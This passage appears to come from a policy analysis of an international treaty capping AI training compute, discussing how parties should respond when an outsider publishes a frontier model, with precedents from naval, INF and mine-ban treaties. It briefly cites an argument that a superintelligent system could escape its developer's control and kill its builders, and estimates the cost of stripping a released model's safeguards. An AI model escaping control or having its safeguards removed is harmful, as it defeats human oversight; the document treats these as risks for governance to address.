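Pressure works better if the outsider also gains something by joining. In the earlier example, staying outside was worth 20 and seven parties had to apply penalties. If membership brings benefits worth 9, the penalties only have to exceed 11, and four parties are enough. Offering benefits also strengthens the parties' legal position, since the shrimp ruling depended heavily on negotiation.

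Chips are the obvious thing to offer. Under the MIRI draft, a new member could buy them with a presumption of approval and run them in monitored facilities. Members could also keep using existing AI models and training new ones below the cap. These benefits might be worth more to a country with few chips than the right to train a larger model. The parties could also offer access to their best permitted models at a guaranteed price and promise not to cut it off for unrelated political reasons. In case A, this promise would address the worry among Mistral's customers about losing access to closed AI.

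The treaty may also need to offer money. The ozone fund paid for new equipment in countries that gave up CFCs. A compute treaty could pay a developer for training runs it has to cancel, or buy the developer's services for public use. Payment should depend on joining and staying in the treaty, because paying a firm to withhold one model would encourage other firms to threaten releases.

Scher and colleagues mention security as another benefit of membership but don't specify what it would include. The parties could promise to share warnings about AI-enabled attacks, help a member that suffers one, and refrain from attacking declared data centres that pass inspection. Governments will remember that Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and later broke that promise. Practical help from the day a state joins would be more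 convincing than a written guarantee.

A voice in decisions is the hardest thing for the MIRI draft to offer. Its governing council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the council agrees, and other members can only make recommendations. If France joined, those two countries could amend the treaty without its consent.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, would have given more countries a say. It proposed a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. All the parties would also meet at least once a year, with one vote each. Scher and colleagues wanted a smaller council that could act faster, though they allow for new members. The parties could offer France a council seat in case A and leave urgent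 technical changes to a smaller group. The ozone treaty's fund divided its 14 committee seats equally between developed and developing countries, which gave the countries receiving the money a real say in how it was spent.

The offer should differ by case. China would probably care most about chips and equal status, and the MIRI draft already gives it equal status. The United States has the chips and would not need access to the parties' models, so in case C the parties have much less to offer. Their best argument would be that their own developers will also stay under the cap, and that American inspectors can check this.

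### Cyber and military action

As a last resort, Article XII of the MIRI draft permits force against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" must be necessary and proportionate, and could include sabotaging a project with cyber operations, seizing chips, or destroying a facility. Except in an emergency, parties must try milder measures first. A party that acts must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The council then reviews the action.

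The threshold can be met without evidence that a project aims at superintelligence. Under Article II, the parties must assume that any unauthorised training above the draft's limits has that aim, and Article XII applies to non-parties. Publishing finished weights would not count as an attempt to create superintelligence, but parties could argue that the training run behind K3, at about ten times the cap, did. Because a commercial model could otherwise become grounds for an air strike, the parties should remove this assumption for non-parties and require separate evidence that a project is dangerous.

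The legal basis for using force is weak. The UN Charter forbids a state from using force against another unless the Security Council authorises it or the state is defending itself. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when it has no time for anything else. Very few accept a right to destroy something that might become dangerous in a few years. Training a model isn't an armed attack. In all three cases, the outsider could also veto any authorisation by the Security Council.

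Cyber operations can also raise legal problems. An operation that physically destroys equipment may count as a use of force, and a less damaging one can still violate the other state's sovereignty.

Scher and colleagues give several precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedent makes a measure look feasible but doesn't prove it works. An earlier strike, however, had discouraging results. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that was larger than its earlier work and pursued with more determination.

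France, China and the United States all have nuclear weapons. The draft's parties promise not to treat a protective action as a provocation, but the country under attack has made no such promise. It could retaliate against the parties' data centres, power grids or forces, and might mistake a limited strike for the start of a wider war. An attack on France would also bring in its NATO allies, including the United States. For a model like K3, no plausible benefit would justify that risk.

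Destroying a data centre would also leave every published copy of the model working. It could delay the developer's next model, but other groups could keep developing the weights they already have. The threat of force might cause more releases, because a developer that expects to lose its data centre can protect its work by publishing the weights before anyone has tested them.

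## Raising or lowering the cap

Pressure on an outsider may take years to work, but the treaty states can change their own limits within weeks. After a release they have five main choices:

- keep the cap where it is
- raise it to match the outsider
- lower it, because the release has taught everyone to get more out of each operation
- lower only the limit on post-training
- allow one supervised project above the cap

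Whether to raise or lower the cap depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap below the amount of compute developers commonly use won't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models.

### How long a hundredfold gap lasts

Suppose an outsider publishes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while the cap is 10^24. The outsider has used a hundred times as much compute as the treaty allows. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, developers under the cap will eventually be able to build an equally capable model:

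years needed = log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table also shows when 10^22 FLOP, a total within reach of a small unmonitored cluster, would be enough.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, the hundredfold gap would last 2.8 to 7.8 years. Moonshot AI's claimed 2.5-fold gain between Kimi K2 and K3, about a year apart,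 is close to the threefold rate.

A sixfold rate is slightly above Ho's range but still plausible, because a later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put many benchmarks on one scale and found faster progress than Ho's first study did.

The 60-fold rate comes from a December 2025 LessWrong post by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft. For each capability level, he tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach it. That minimum fell about 60-fold a year by his preferred average and 16-fold by the median. He described the work as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. The rate measures how fast developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached, which they can do partly by distilling the stronger model. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how fast the frontier moves, but it is more relevant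 after an open release, when anyone can distil the outsider's model. Aguirre's counting rule would remove that shortcut for developers who obey it.

All three rates describe progress without a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that this switch helped large training runs much more than small ones. If future improvements follow the same pattern, developers who can't go above 10^24 FLOP will progress more slowly than these average rates. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

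A ban on research changes the calculation more than any of this. If the MIRI draft's ban slowed progress in party states to 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take 11 years, and at 1.2-fold it would take 25. Developers in party states could still copy methods that the outsider publishes, but for runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft allows only techniques on a whitelist kept by its technical body. The parties would therefore largely control how quickly the gap closes.

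The calculation covers only one published model, but the outsider will probably train others. If it keeps using 10^26 FLOP and the latest methods, its newest model will stay well ahead of anything built under the cap.

### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a cap that stays at 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year. Scher and colleagues point out that the minimum size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would need to shrink at the same rate.

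| Years from now | Compute that a 10^24 model would take with today's methods | Cap that holds capability steady | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

By the third year, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to eventually become dangerous too, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. This is one of their main reasons for banning research as well as large training runs.

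Inspectors would have trouble long before that. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, monitoring declared facilities and tracking new chips would keep working, but finding hidden chips would not. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden cluster of about 1,000 H100s running at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. If the cap were 10^23 FLOP, a hundred of these chips could break it in the same time, and they would fit in an ordinary office building.

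Sales records help, but they show who bought the chips rather than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, yet identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. (Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so an intelligence service should do better.)

### Arguments for and against each choice

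**Keeping the cap.** A single release rarely removes the reason for having a cap. K3 is a long way from superintelligence, and the parties can download and study it like anyone else. Keeping the cap also shows governments that want a higher one that a release won't get it for them. The main drawback is that developers in party states lose customers to a model they may not match. Ministers will find it hard to defend a rule that seems to hold back only their own companies. Capability can also rise under an unchanged cap, so parties that want to hold capability steady can't leave the cap where it is.

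The parties could raise the cap to match the compute the outsider used. Once a strong model is freely available to everyone, letting supervised developers build an equally strong one adds little danger. A higher cap would also give members less reason to leave the treaty. But with the same compute, members could train a stronger model than the outsider's. If the parties' best laboratory gets twice as much out of each operation, it needs only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

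Repeated raises compound quickly. If an outsider trained at three times the cap every year and the parties matched it each time, the cap would reach 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP after four years. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, that much compute could then train a model that would take about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP to train today.

If K3's methods really are 2.5 times as productive, lowering the cap to 4 × 10^23 FLOP would keep capability where it was before the release. That cap would forbid a training run as large as Solar Open 2's (9 × 10^23 FLOP) but allow one as large as AliceAI 80B's (3.3 × 10^23 FLOP). But the lower cap would restrict only developers who obey the treaty, so the outsider's lead would grow. The parties could instead leave Moonshot's methods off the whitelist and have inspectors look for them in training code. This is more precise than a general cut,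 but it wouldn't affect anyone training on a small unmonitored cluster.

**Lowering only the post-training limit** would directly restrict how far people can build on a strong released model. Cutting the limit from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP would reduce the further training someone could lawfully give K3 from about 160 billion tokens to 16 billion. Developers could still train new models from scratch under the main cap. The rule would also be simple for inspectors to apply, because any post-training run large enough to need their approval would be illegal.

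A lower limit would again be weak against small unmonitored clusters. Removing a model's safeguards takes less than 10^22 FLOP anyway. At $3 per chip-hour, 1,000 hours on an H100 costs $3,000 and provides about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A lower limit would therefore stop companies from selling heavily retrained versions of K3 but would do little to stop criminals.

The parties could allow one supervised project above the cap. Article IV of the MIRI draft already lets the technical body authorise larger runs under its oversight for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for other activities that the body's head considers safe. A single project in a guarded facility could build a model for cyber defence without reopening the race between companies. However, a general-purpose model meant to match a rival's would be hard to call safe. The host country would learn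 the most from it, and if someone stole the weights, the parties would have a second uncontrolled release to deal with.

The parties can also use the outsider's published model for defence. A project of their own makes sense mainly when the outsider keeps a much stronger model private, which is most likely in case C, where the United States is outside the treaty.

After a release like K3, the parties should probably keep the main cap and cut the post-training limit. They would give up little and could reverse the cut if it proved pointless.

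### Who can change the limits

The MIRI draft allows thresholds to be changed without amending the treaty. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, proposes a new threshold, which either the United States or China can veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both countries to agree. The Council can also dismiss the Director-General, who is therefore unlikely to defy either country for long.

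The parties should limit the emergency power to cuts. The draft doesn't say that emergency changes may only tighten the limits, so a Director-General could decide that falling behind an outsider was a security risk and raise the cap. The increase would last thirty days, long enough for about 5,100 of Nvidia's B300 chips to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the model would still exist after the higher cap lapsed. A mistaken cut would only delay some projects for a month.

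For slower decisions, Article XIII lets the technical body test models from declared training runs, which would show how much capability each amount of compute now provides. Under the draft, all the parties would also hold a conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

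The Montreal Protocol gives ordinary members more power. Two-thirds of the parties can change the timetable for chemicals the protocol already controls, if they include most developed and most developing countries. The decision binds all parties, including those who voted against it, without ratification by any parliament, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. A similar rule would give France a reason to join in case A, but the United States and China would be reluctant to let other countries outvote them on AI.

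### The naval treaty of 1936

The Second London Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for a cap that rises when outsiders exceed it. Japan walked out of the negotiations in January 1936, and Italy refused to sign. The United States, France, Britain and several of its dominions signed on 25 March. The text, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. It offered members several ways to exceed its limits:

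- The gun limit would rise to 16 inches automatically if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which included Japan and Italy, had not accepted the smaller size by 1 April 1937.
- Members could not start cruisers above 8,000 tons before 1943. But a member that believed another country's shipbuilding threatened its security could build up to 10,000 tons after notifying the others, who could then do the same.
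- Article 25 let members exceed the limits on battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines if an outsider did so first. They had to notify each other and spend three months trying to agree on how far to go.

Japan refused the 14-inch gun limit, so the limit rose on schedule. France did not ratify the treaty until June 1937, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty in respect of the United Kingdom* (1936), so the 14-inch limit never bound anyone. The United States fitted 16-inch guns to its new battleships. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its own battleships because a redesign would have delayed the ships by about 18 months.

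The tonnage limit took longer to change. Navy General Board notes that the treaty had no provision for raising it automatically, though some accounts say that it, too, rose that way. Time reported that in early 1938 the treaty powers heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. On 12 February Japan refused to say. In its reply, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, Japan argued that disclosing its plans would not contribute to fair disarmament unless the size of navies was also limited.

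The members disagreed about what to do next. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wanted no new upper limit. But he conceded in a telegram of 8 March (State Department's Office of the Historian, 1938) that the evidence for invoking Article 25 was not completely convincing. France said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

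On 30 June 1938 the three governments settled on 45,000 tons. As Hansard (1938) records, Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on. He added that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for now. Germany accepted the new limit in a separate agreement the same day. The Soviet Union did so the following week, as Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938) reported. Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

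The tonnage reported for Japan had been too low. In November 1937, Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Japanese designers had been working on it since 1934, so the treaty's escape clauses didn't cause it, though the treaty didn't prevent it either. The Second World War effectively ended the treaty in September 1939. The United States went on to build 45,000-ton battleships, but Britain never finished the 40,000-ton ships it had planned.

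The escape clauses helped keep the members together, and Italy eventually accepted the looser limit. But the members raised the tonnage limit because of a rumour, and states in a compute treaty might similarly raise their cap after a doubtful estimate of an outsider's training run. The naval treaty's members also had more time to correct a mistake, because a battleship took years to build, while a laboratory that already has the chips could use a higher cap within weeks.

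### What a rising cap rewards

Raising the cap reduces the advantage of a firm that profits from its rivals' restraint, but it also brings a government that wants to end the cap closer to its goal.

A government that might eventually join also has a reason to wait. Suppose it would lose 10 units of benefit by joining under the present cap, but only 4 under a cap raised to match its best model. If the penalties for publishing that model come to less than 6 units, it does better to publish first and join afterwards. Laboratories inside the treaty may also welcome foreign releases, since each one strengthens their case for a higher cap.

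Members may leave the treaty if the cap never rises. Suppose a member values the treaty at 10 and loses 3 for every factor of ten by which an outsider's compute exceeds the cap. The member stays when the outsider uses a thousand times the cap, because it loses only 9, but leaves at ten thousand times, when it loses 12. In practice it might leave sooner, because the treaty also provides less safety as the outsider advances.

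The parties can avoid part of this dilemma by raising the cap when an outsider joins rather than when it publishes. In case B, they could offer to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP on the day China accepts inspections. Their own developers would get the same relief as if the cap were raised to match K3, but only if China joined. Until China accepted the offer, the parties would also have to refuse to raise the cap after any release, or China could get the higher cap without joining.

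### Automatic formulas and negotiated changes

An automatic formula is fast and predictable. The naval gun clause could work this way because it was easy to check whether Japan had agreed by a certain date. A formula that matched the cap to an outsider's compute would be much harder to apply. The estimates for K3 differ by a factor of five, so the new cap would be just as uncertain. An outsider that wanted the cap raised could also exaggerate how much compute it had used.

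Finke warns that companies with money at stake will try to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever the condition was meant to achieve. A laboratory in a member state could even fund a foreign release to trigger a higher cap. A model's test results would be a better trigger than its training compute, because anyone can repeat the tests on published weights. But developers can train a model for particular tests, so the treaty's testers would need to keep some tests secret.

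The result of negotiations over the cap depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Under Article 25 of the naval treaty, each member could act independently after three months. The Americans, who wanted the most freedom, could therefore wait, and the final figure was higher than Britain wanted. In the MIRI draft, the cap stays where it is unless both the United States and China accept a change. This rule favors whichever country wants to keep the cap unchanged and makes a hasty increase unlikely.

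The safest arrangement would lower the cap by formula and raise it by negotiation. Each year the technical body would measure how much more capability developers were getting from the same compute, and the cap would fall by that factor unless the Council voted to block the cut. The cuts should end at a floor, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, because inspectors would struggle to find violations below it. If that factor were three each year, the cap would reach the floor in about two years. After that, the parties could hold capability steady only by restricting research and the use of new methods.

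## Suspending or leaving the treaty

Changing the cap makes sense only if the treaty is still worth having. After outsiders publish a strong model, some ministers will say that the treaty has failed and that their country should leave. To judge that claim, officials need to know what the treaty was meant to achieve.

### What counts as defeat

A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence fails if an outsider can reach superintelligence no matter what the parties do, or if someone can train it on clusters too small for inspectors to find. Kimi K3 did not bring about either of these conditions.

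If the treaty was meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, such as help with designing a virus, and a published model spreads one of them, the parties may still be able to keep the next one from spreading. Some parties may mainly want time for safety research and better defences. If they expected the treaty to give them eight years and a release cuts that to six, the treaty is probably still worth keeping.

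A model well short of superintelligence could defeat the MIRI draft as written, because the draft lets people keep running existing models. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says that this suits a world where nobody has trained a dangerous model, and that otherwise a treaty would have to set different limits. Scher and colleagues describe two kinds of model that would force such a change. One could cause a catastrophe just by being run. The other could do much of the work of AI research, and so find training methods efficient enough to make up for the limits on chips. If an outsider published either, the parties would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would require more intrusive inspections, so the parties would need a stricter treaty, and leaving the existing one would not help.

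### The legal ways out

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave or suspend a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Otherwise it needs one of the convention's general grounds. The best known is a serious breach by another party, which doesn't cover a non-party publishing a frontier model, because a non-party has no obligations under the treaty.

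Many arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article XV of the MIRI draft uses this formula. The leaving state makes the judgement itself, so a government could cite an outsider's release of a frontier model without having to prove its case to a court.

Scher and colleagues say that the draft's conditions for leaving go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places that the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains exposed to force under Article XII if it appears to be working towards superintelligence.

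A state that wants to leave because an outsider is overtaking it would therefore have to give up the chips it needs to compete. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would probably break the treaty by keeping its chips, and inspections would then end when the other parties most needed them. It would be better to let a state that leaves for this reason keep its chips, on condition that inspectors can continue to count them.

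Article XV has no provision for suspension. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that a right to leave can include the lesser right to suspend, but only on the same conditions. On that reading, a state acting alone under the MIRI draft would have to wait 12 months even to suspend the treaty. All the parties together could agree to suspend it immediately. The Vienna Convention also lets some of the parties suspend a treaty among themselves, provided that they don't harm the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Suspending a compute cap this way would rarely meet that test, because a stronger model in two countries affects all the others.

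The treaty should also cover what happens when a state takes back its notice of withdrawal. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal. A compute treaty could avoid such a dispute by requiring a state that takes back its notice to start the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

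### Fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform

A state also can't rely on a change that its own breach caused.

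Finke thinks a likely case for Article 62 would be a non-party that gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. This is politically plausible, since few governments would accept a cap if they expected an outsider to overtake them, but the legal argument is weak, mainly because the parties would have foreseen the change. The MIRI draft restricts chip sales to non-parties and authorises force against them, and MIRI lists countries outside the agreement among the main reasons it might fail. Finke himself recommends a withdrawal clause for this situation, which would make it hard for a state to argue that the change was unforeseen.

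The obligations would not change much either. A party that promised not to train above 10^24 FLOP would still have to do exactly that, at a higher price. In the Fisheries Jurisdiction case of 1973, the International Court of Justice said that a change must make performance essentially different from what the state originally undertook. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use political and economic change to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has found the conditions met since the Vienna Convention came into force. (The European Union's court came close in 1998, when it found no obvious error in the decision to suspend a trade agreement with Yugoslavia after war broke out there.)

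Ukraine recently tried this argument in response to the conduct of Russia, which is not a party to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines gave it an "asymmetric advantage" that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined. Ukraine suspended the convention on 17 July 2025, and the law suspending it cited Article 62.

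Switzerland and several other states objected. In December 2025, a meeting of the convention's members concluded that the convention does not permit suspension and that Ukraine was still bound. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that Article 62 doesn't cover armed conflict, and that the convention applies "under any circumstances". Kolb thinks the war could arguably count as a fundamental change, but says that Ukraine still had to consult the other members before acting.

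Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had the same worry about Russia and used the convention's ordinary withdrawal clause, which requires six months' notice. They left without a serious legal dispute. Ukraine could not leave this way during its war, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. Members of a compute treaty with a usable withdrawal clause would have little reason to rely on Article 62.

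### How much notice a state should give

Finke looked at how earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer end. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty has served its purpose and lapses. Some have an end date, and most say only how an individual state can leave. If a compute treaty were written the same way, ministers would have no agreed test of whether a model released by outsiders had defeated it, so they would have to argue about the test and the release at the same time.

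Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving the treaty. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months. If a party could leave in the same time, it could start a run above the cap as soon as the outsider was ready. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau.

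The argument holds if the party notices the construction immediately. An outsider that starts building on 1 January and then trains for 100 days has its model in early August. A party that gives four months' notice on 1 January can finish a run of the same length at about the same time. If the party takes two months to discover the building site, it finishes in October. Under the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period, it would finish the following April even if it gave notice on 1 January.

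However, Finke assumes a cap about as high as a frontier training run in a single American data centre. To reach the MIRI draft's cap, an outsider needs only about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 100 days. Many existing data centres have that many, so the outsider needn't build a new one, and treaty members get no warning from construction. They also get none after a release, because the outsider has already trained the model.

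A long notice period also forces states to decide early whether to leave. Suppose intelligence agencies expect an outsider to reach a decisive capability in 18 months, and a party would need five months to train and test a comparable model. If the treaty requires 12 months' notice, the party has to announce its departure within a month. If it requires four, the party can keep negotiating for nine months and may find that it doesn't need to leave. But short notice also gives the remaining parties less time to respond.

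The compute cap and chip inspections can have different notice periods. The treaty could release a state from the cap after four months but require it to accept inspections for another year. The other parties would then see how far it had exceeded the cap before deciding whether to withdraw from it too.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. China never joined and built many such missiles.

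The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. It had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and in 2017 of deploying it. Russia denied both charges. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations, citing the same violation, and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019).

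The argument for leaving the treaty because of China predated the accusation against Russia. John Bolton made it in 2011, and he was national security adviser when President Trump announced the decision to leave in October 2018. RFE/RL (2018) reported Trump as saying that the United States would have to develop the missiles "unless Russia comes to us and China comes to us" and all three agreed not to. Two days later he told reporters that China was part of his reason for leaving. Hellman (2018) suggested in *Chinese missile build-up has also strained US-Russia nuclear arms pact* that China was perhaps the real target.

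Russia was a party to the INF Treaty, so its breach allowed the United States to suspend the treaty at once. China's missiles could not have justified an immediate suspension, because China was not a party. They might have counted as an extraordinary event, but the United States did not need to test that. If a member wanted to leave a compute treaty because of an outsider, it would have no breach to rely on unless another member had secretly broken the cap.

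Critics said the United States did not need to leave the INF Treaty to counter China. In July 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American military officer, told Congress that the United States could already hit targets in China with missiles launched from aircraft and ships, which the treaty allowed. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty* (2018) added that an American exit would free Russia to produce the 9M729 without limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Trashes Another Treaty* (2018) argued that the United States would be worse off outside the treaty, even taking the threat from China into account.

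Russia suspended its own obligations under the INF Treaty shortly after the American announcement. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The Pentagon had prepared by starting research in 2017 that the treaty permitted. Finding somewhere to put the missiles took longer. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, wanted them in Asia as soon as possible, while Australia and South Korea said nobody had asked them to host any. The US Army first took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in April 2024. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine that November. In August 2025 it ended its promise not to deploy such weapons first, and China has accepted no limits on them.

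The exit removed the limits on Russia at once, although this loss was smaller than it looks because Russia was probably already ignoring them. The United States gained a new option against China only after almost five years. A party that left a compute treaty would benefit much sooner, because it could start a training run on chips it already had, but it would release its rivals just as quickly. In case A, if the United States left because of a French model, every Chinese laboratory could resume training above the cap, and Chinese laboratories are much bigger competitors than Mistral.

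Given Selva's objection, a minister who wants to leave could usefully ask what the country would do outside the treaty that it can't do inside. Under the MIRI draft, a country can run the outsider's model, test it and defend against it without leaving, but it would have to leave to train a stronger one.

### Whether publication leaves the parties level

A published model is a weaker reason to leave than a secret one. If a non-party kept a powerful model to itself, only its own companies and armed forces could use it, and the parties might not know how good it was. When the non-party publishes the weights, the parties get the same model on the same day. They can test it, give it to their security teams and offer it to their businesses. The release may make the world more dangerous, but it doesn't give the publisher a better model than the parties have.

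A developer that publishes a model still has the chips, staff, training data and in-house tests that produced it, and is probably already working on a successor. Moonshot AI released the weights of K3.1 Pro little more than three months after those of K3. If a developer finishes a new model every six months and publishes each one three months later, then half the time it has a newer model that the treaty's parties can't use.

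The treaty also limits what the parties may do with the published model. Under the MIRI draft, their developers can't use more than 10^23 FLOP to train it further, while the publisher can use any amount. The publisher may also have more chips, which would let it run more copies.

Publishing a frontier model removes most of the advantage the outsider gets from it, but the parties can infer little from that about the outsider's next model. The outsider can also stop publishing without warning. If a developer that has always published its best model starts to keep it private, the parties should worry more than they did about the releases.

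Before advising anyone to leave, officials should therefore look for evidence that the developer has unpublished models better than its published ones. They can test the developer's paid services, estimate how many chips it has, and compare the results with its published models. In case C they would find such evidence immediately, because the best American models are closed.

Even a real lead by an outsider is a reason to race only if the winner can control what it builds. Scher argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a system that escapes its developer's control would also kill the people who built it. If a government joined the treaty because it believed this, it would gain nothing by building superintelligence first and would have more reason to press the outsider to stop. If it now thinks the danger was exaggerated, it should say so and ask for a review of the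 treaty, regardless of what outsiders are publishing.

If millions of people use a released model trained at ten times the cap for two years without serious harm, that is some evidence that the cap is stricter than it needs to be. Finke treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence that relaxing the limits is safe. More powerful models could behave differently, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately.

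### Partial retreats

The parties don't have to choose between the whole treaty and none of it.

**The parties could lift the cap but keep the inspections.** Developers could train models of any size, while inspectors continued to count chips, visit data centres and receive notice of large training runs. Each party would know roughly what the others were doing, so it would be less likely to race because it wrongly believed another party was racing. The parties could also restore the cap later without having to find the chips again. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could lift the cap by agreeing to a very high threshold, and the articles on monitoring would stay in force.

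Russia did roughly the opposite with New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States then had to rely more on its own intelligence to check whether it did. Vice Admiral David Kriete, an American commander, had warned in 2019 that losing the treaty's "very, very robust verification regime" would leave gaps to fill, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty expired in February 2026.

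Inspections would be harder to keep once the parties were competing. Under the MIRI draft, developers hand over their code and data before a monitored run, and an American laboratory in a race wouldn't want to show those to Chinese inspectors. The parties would probably have to settle for checking the number and location of chips and the compute used in each run.

**The parties could suspend the cap for a fixed term.** Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that Ukraine's parliament suspended the mine ban until Russia's aggression has completely stopped. A suspension with an open condition like that can last for many years. A fixed date is better for a compute treaty because the cap then returns unless the parties vote to extend the suspension. But Finke warns that a known date gives companies something to lobby around and time to prepare.

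The larger problem is that models trained during a suspension would remain after it ends. In six months, 100,000 B300 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than a thousand times the MIRI draft's cap. A suspension should therefore include a temporary compute cap no higher than the parties need to match the outsider.

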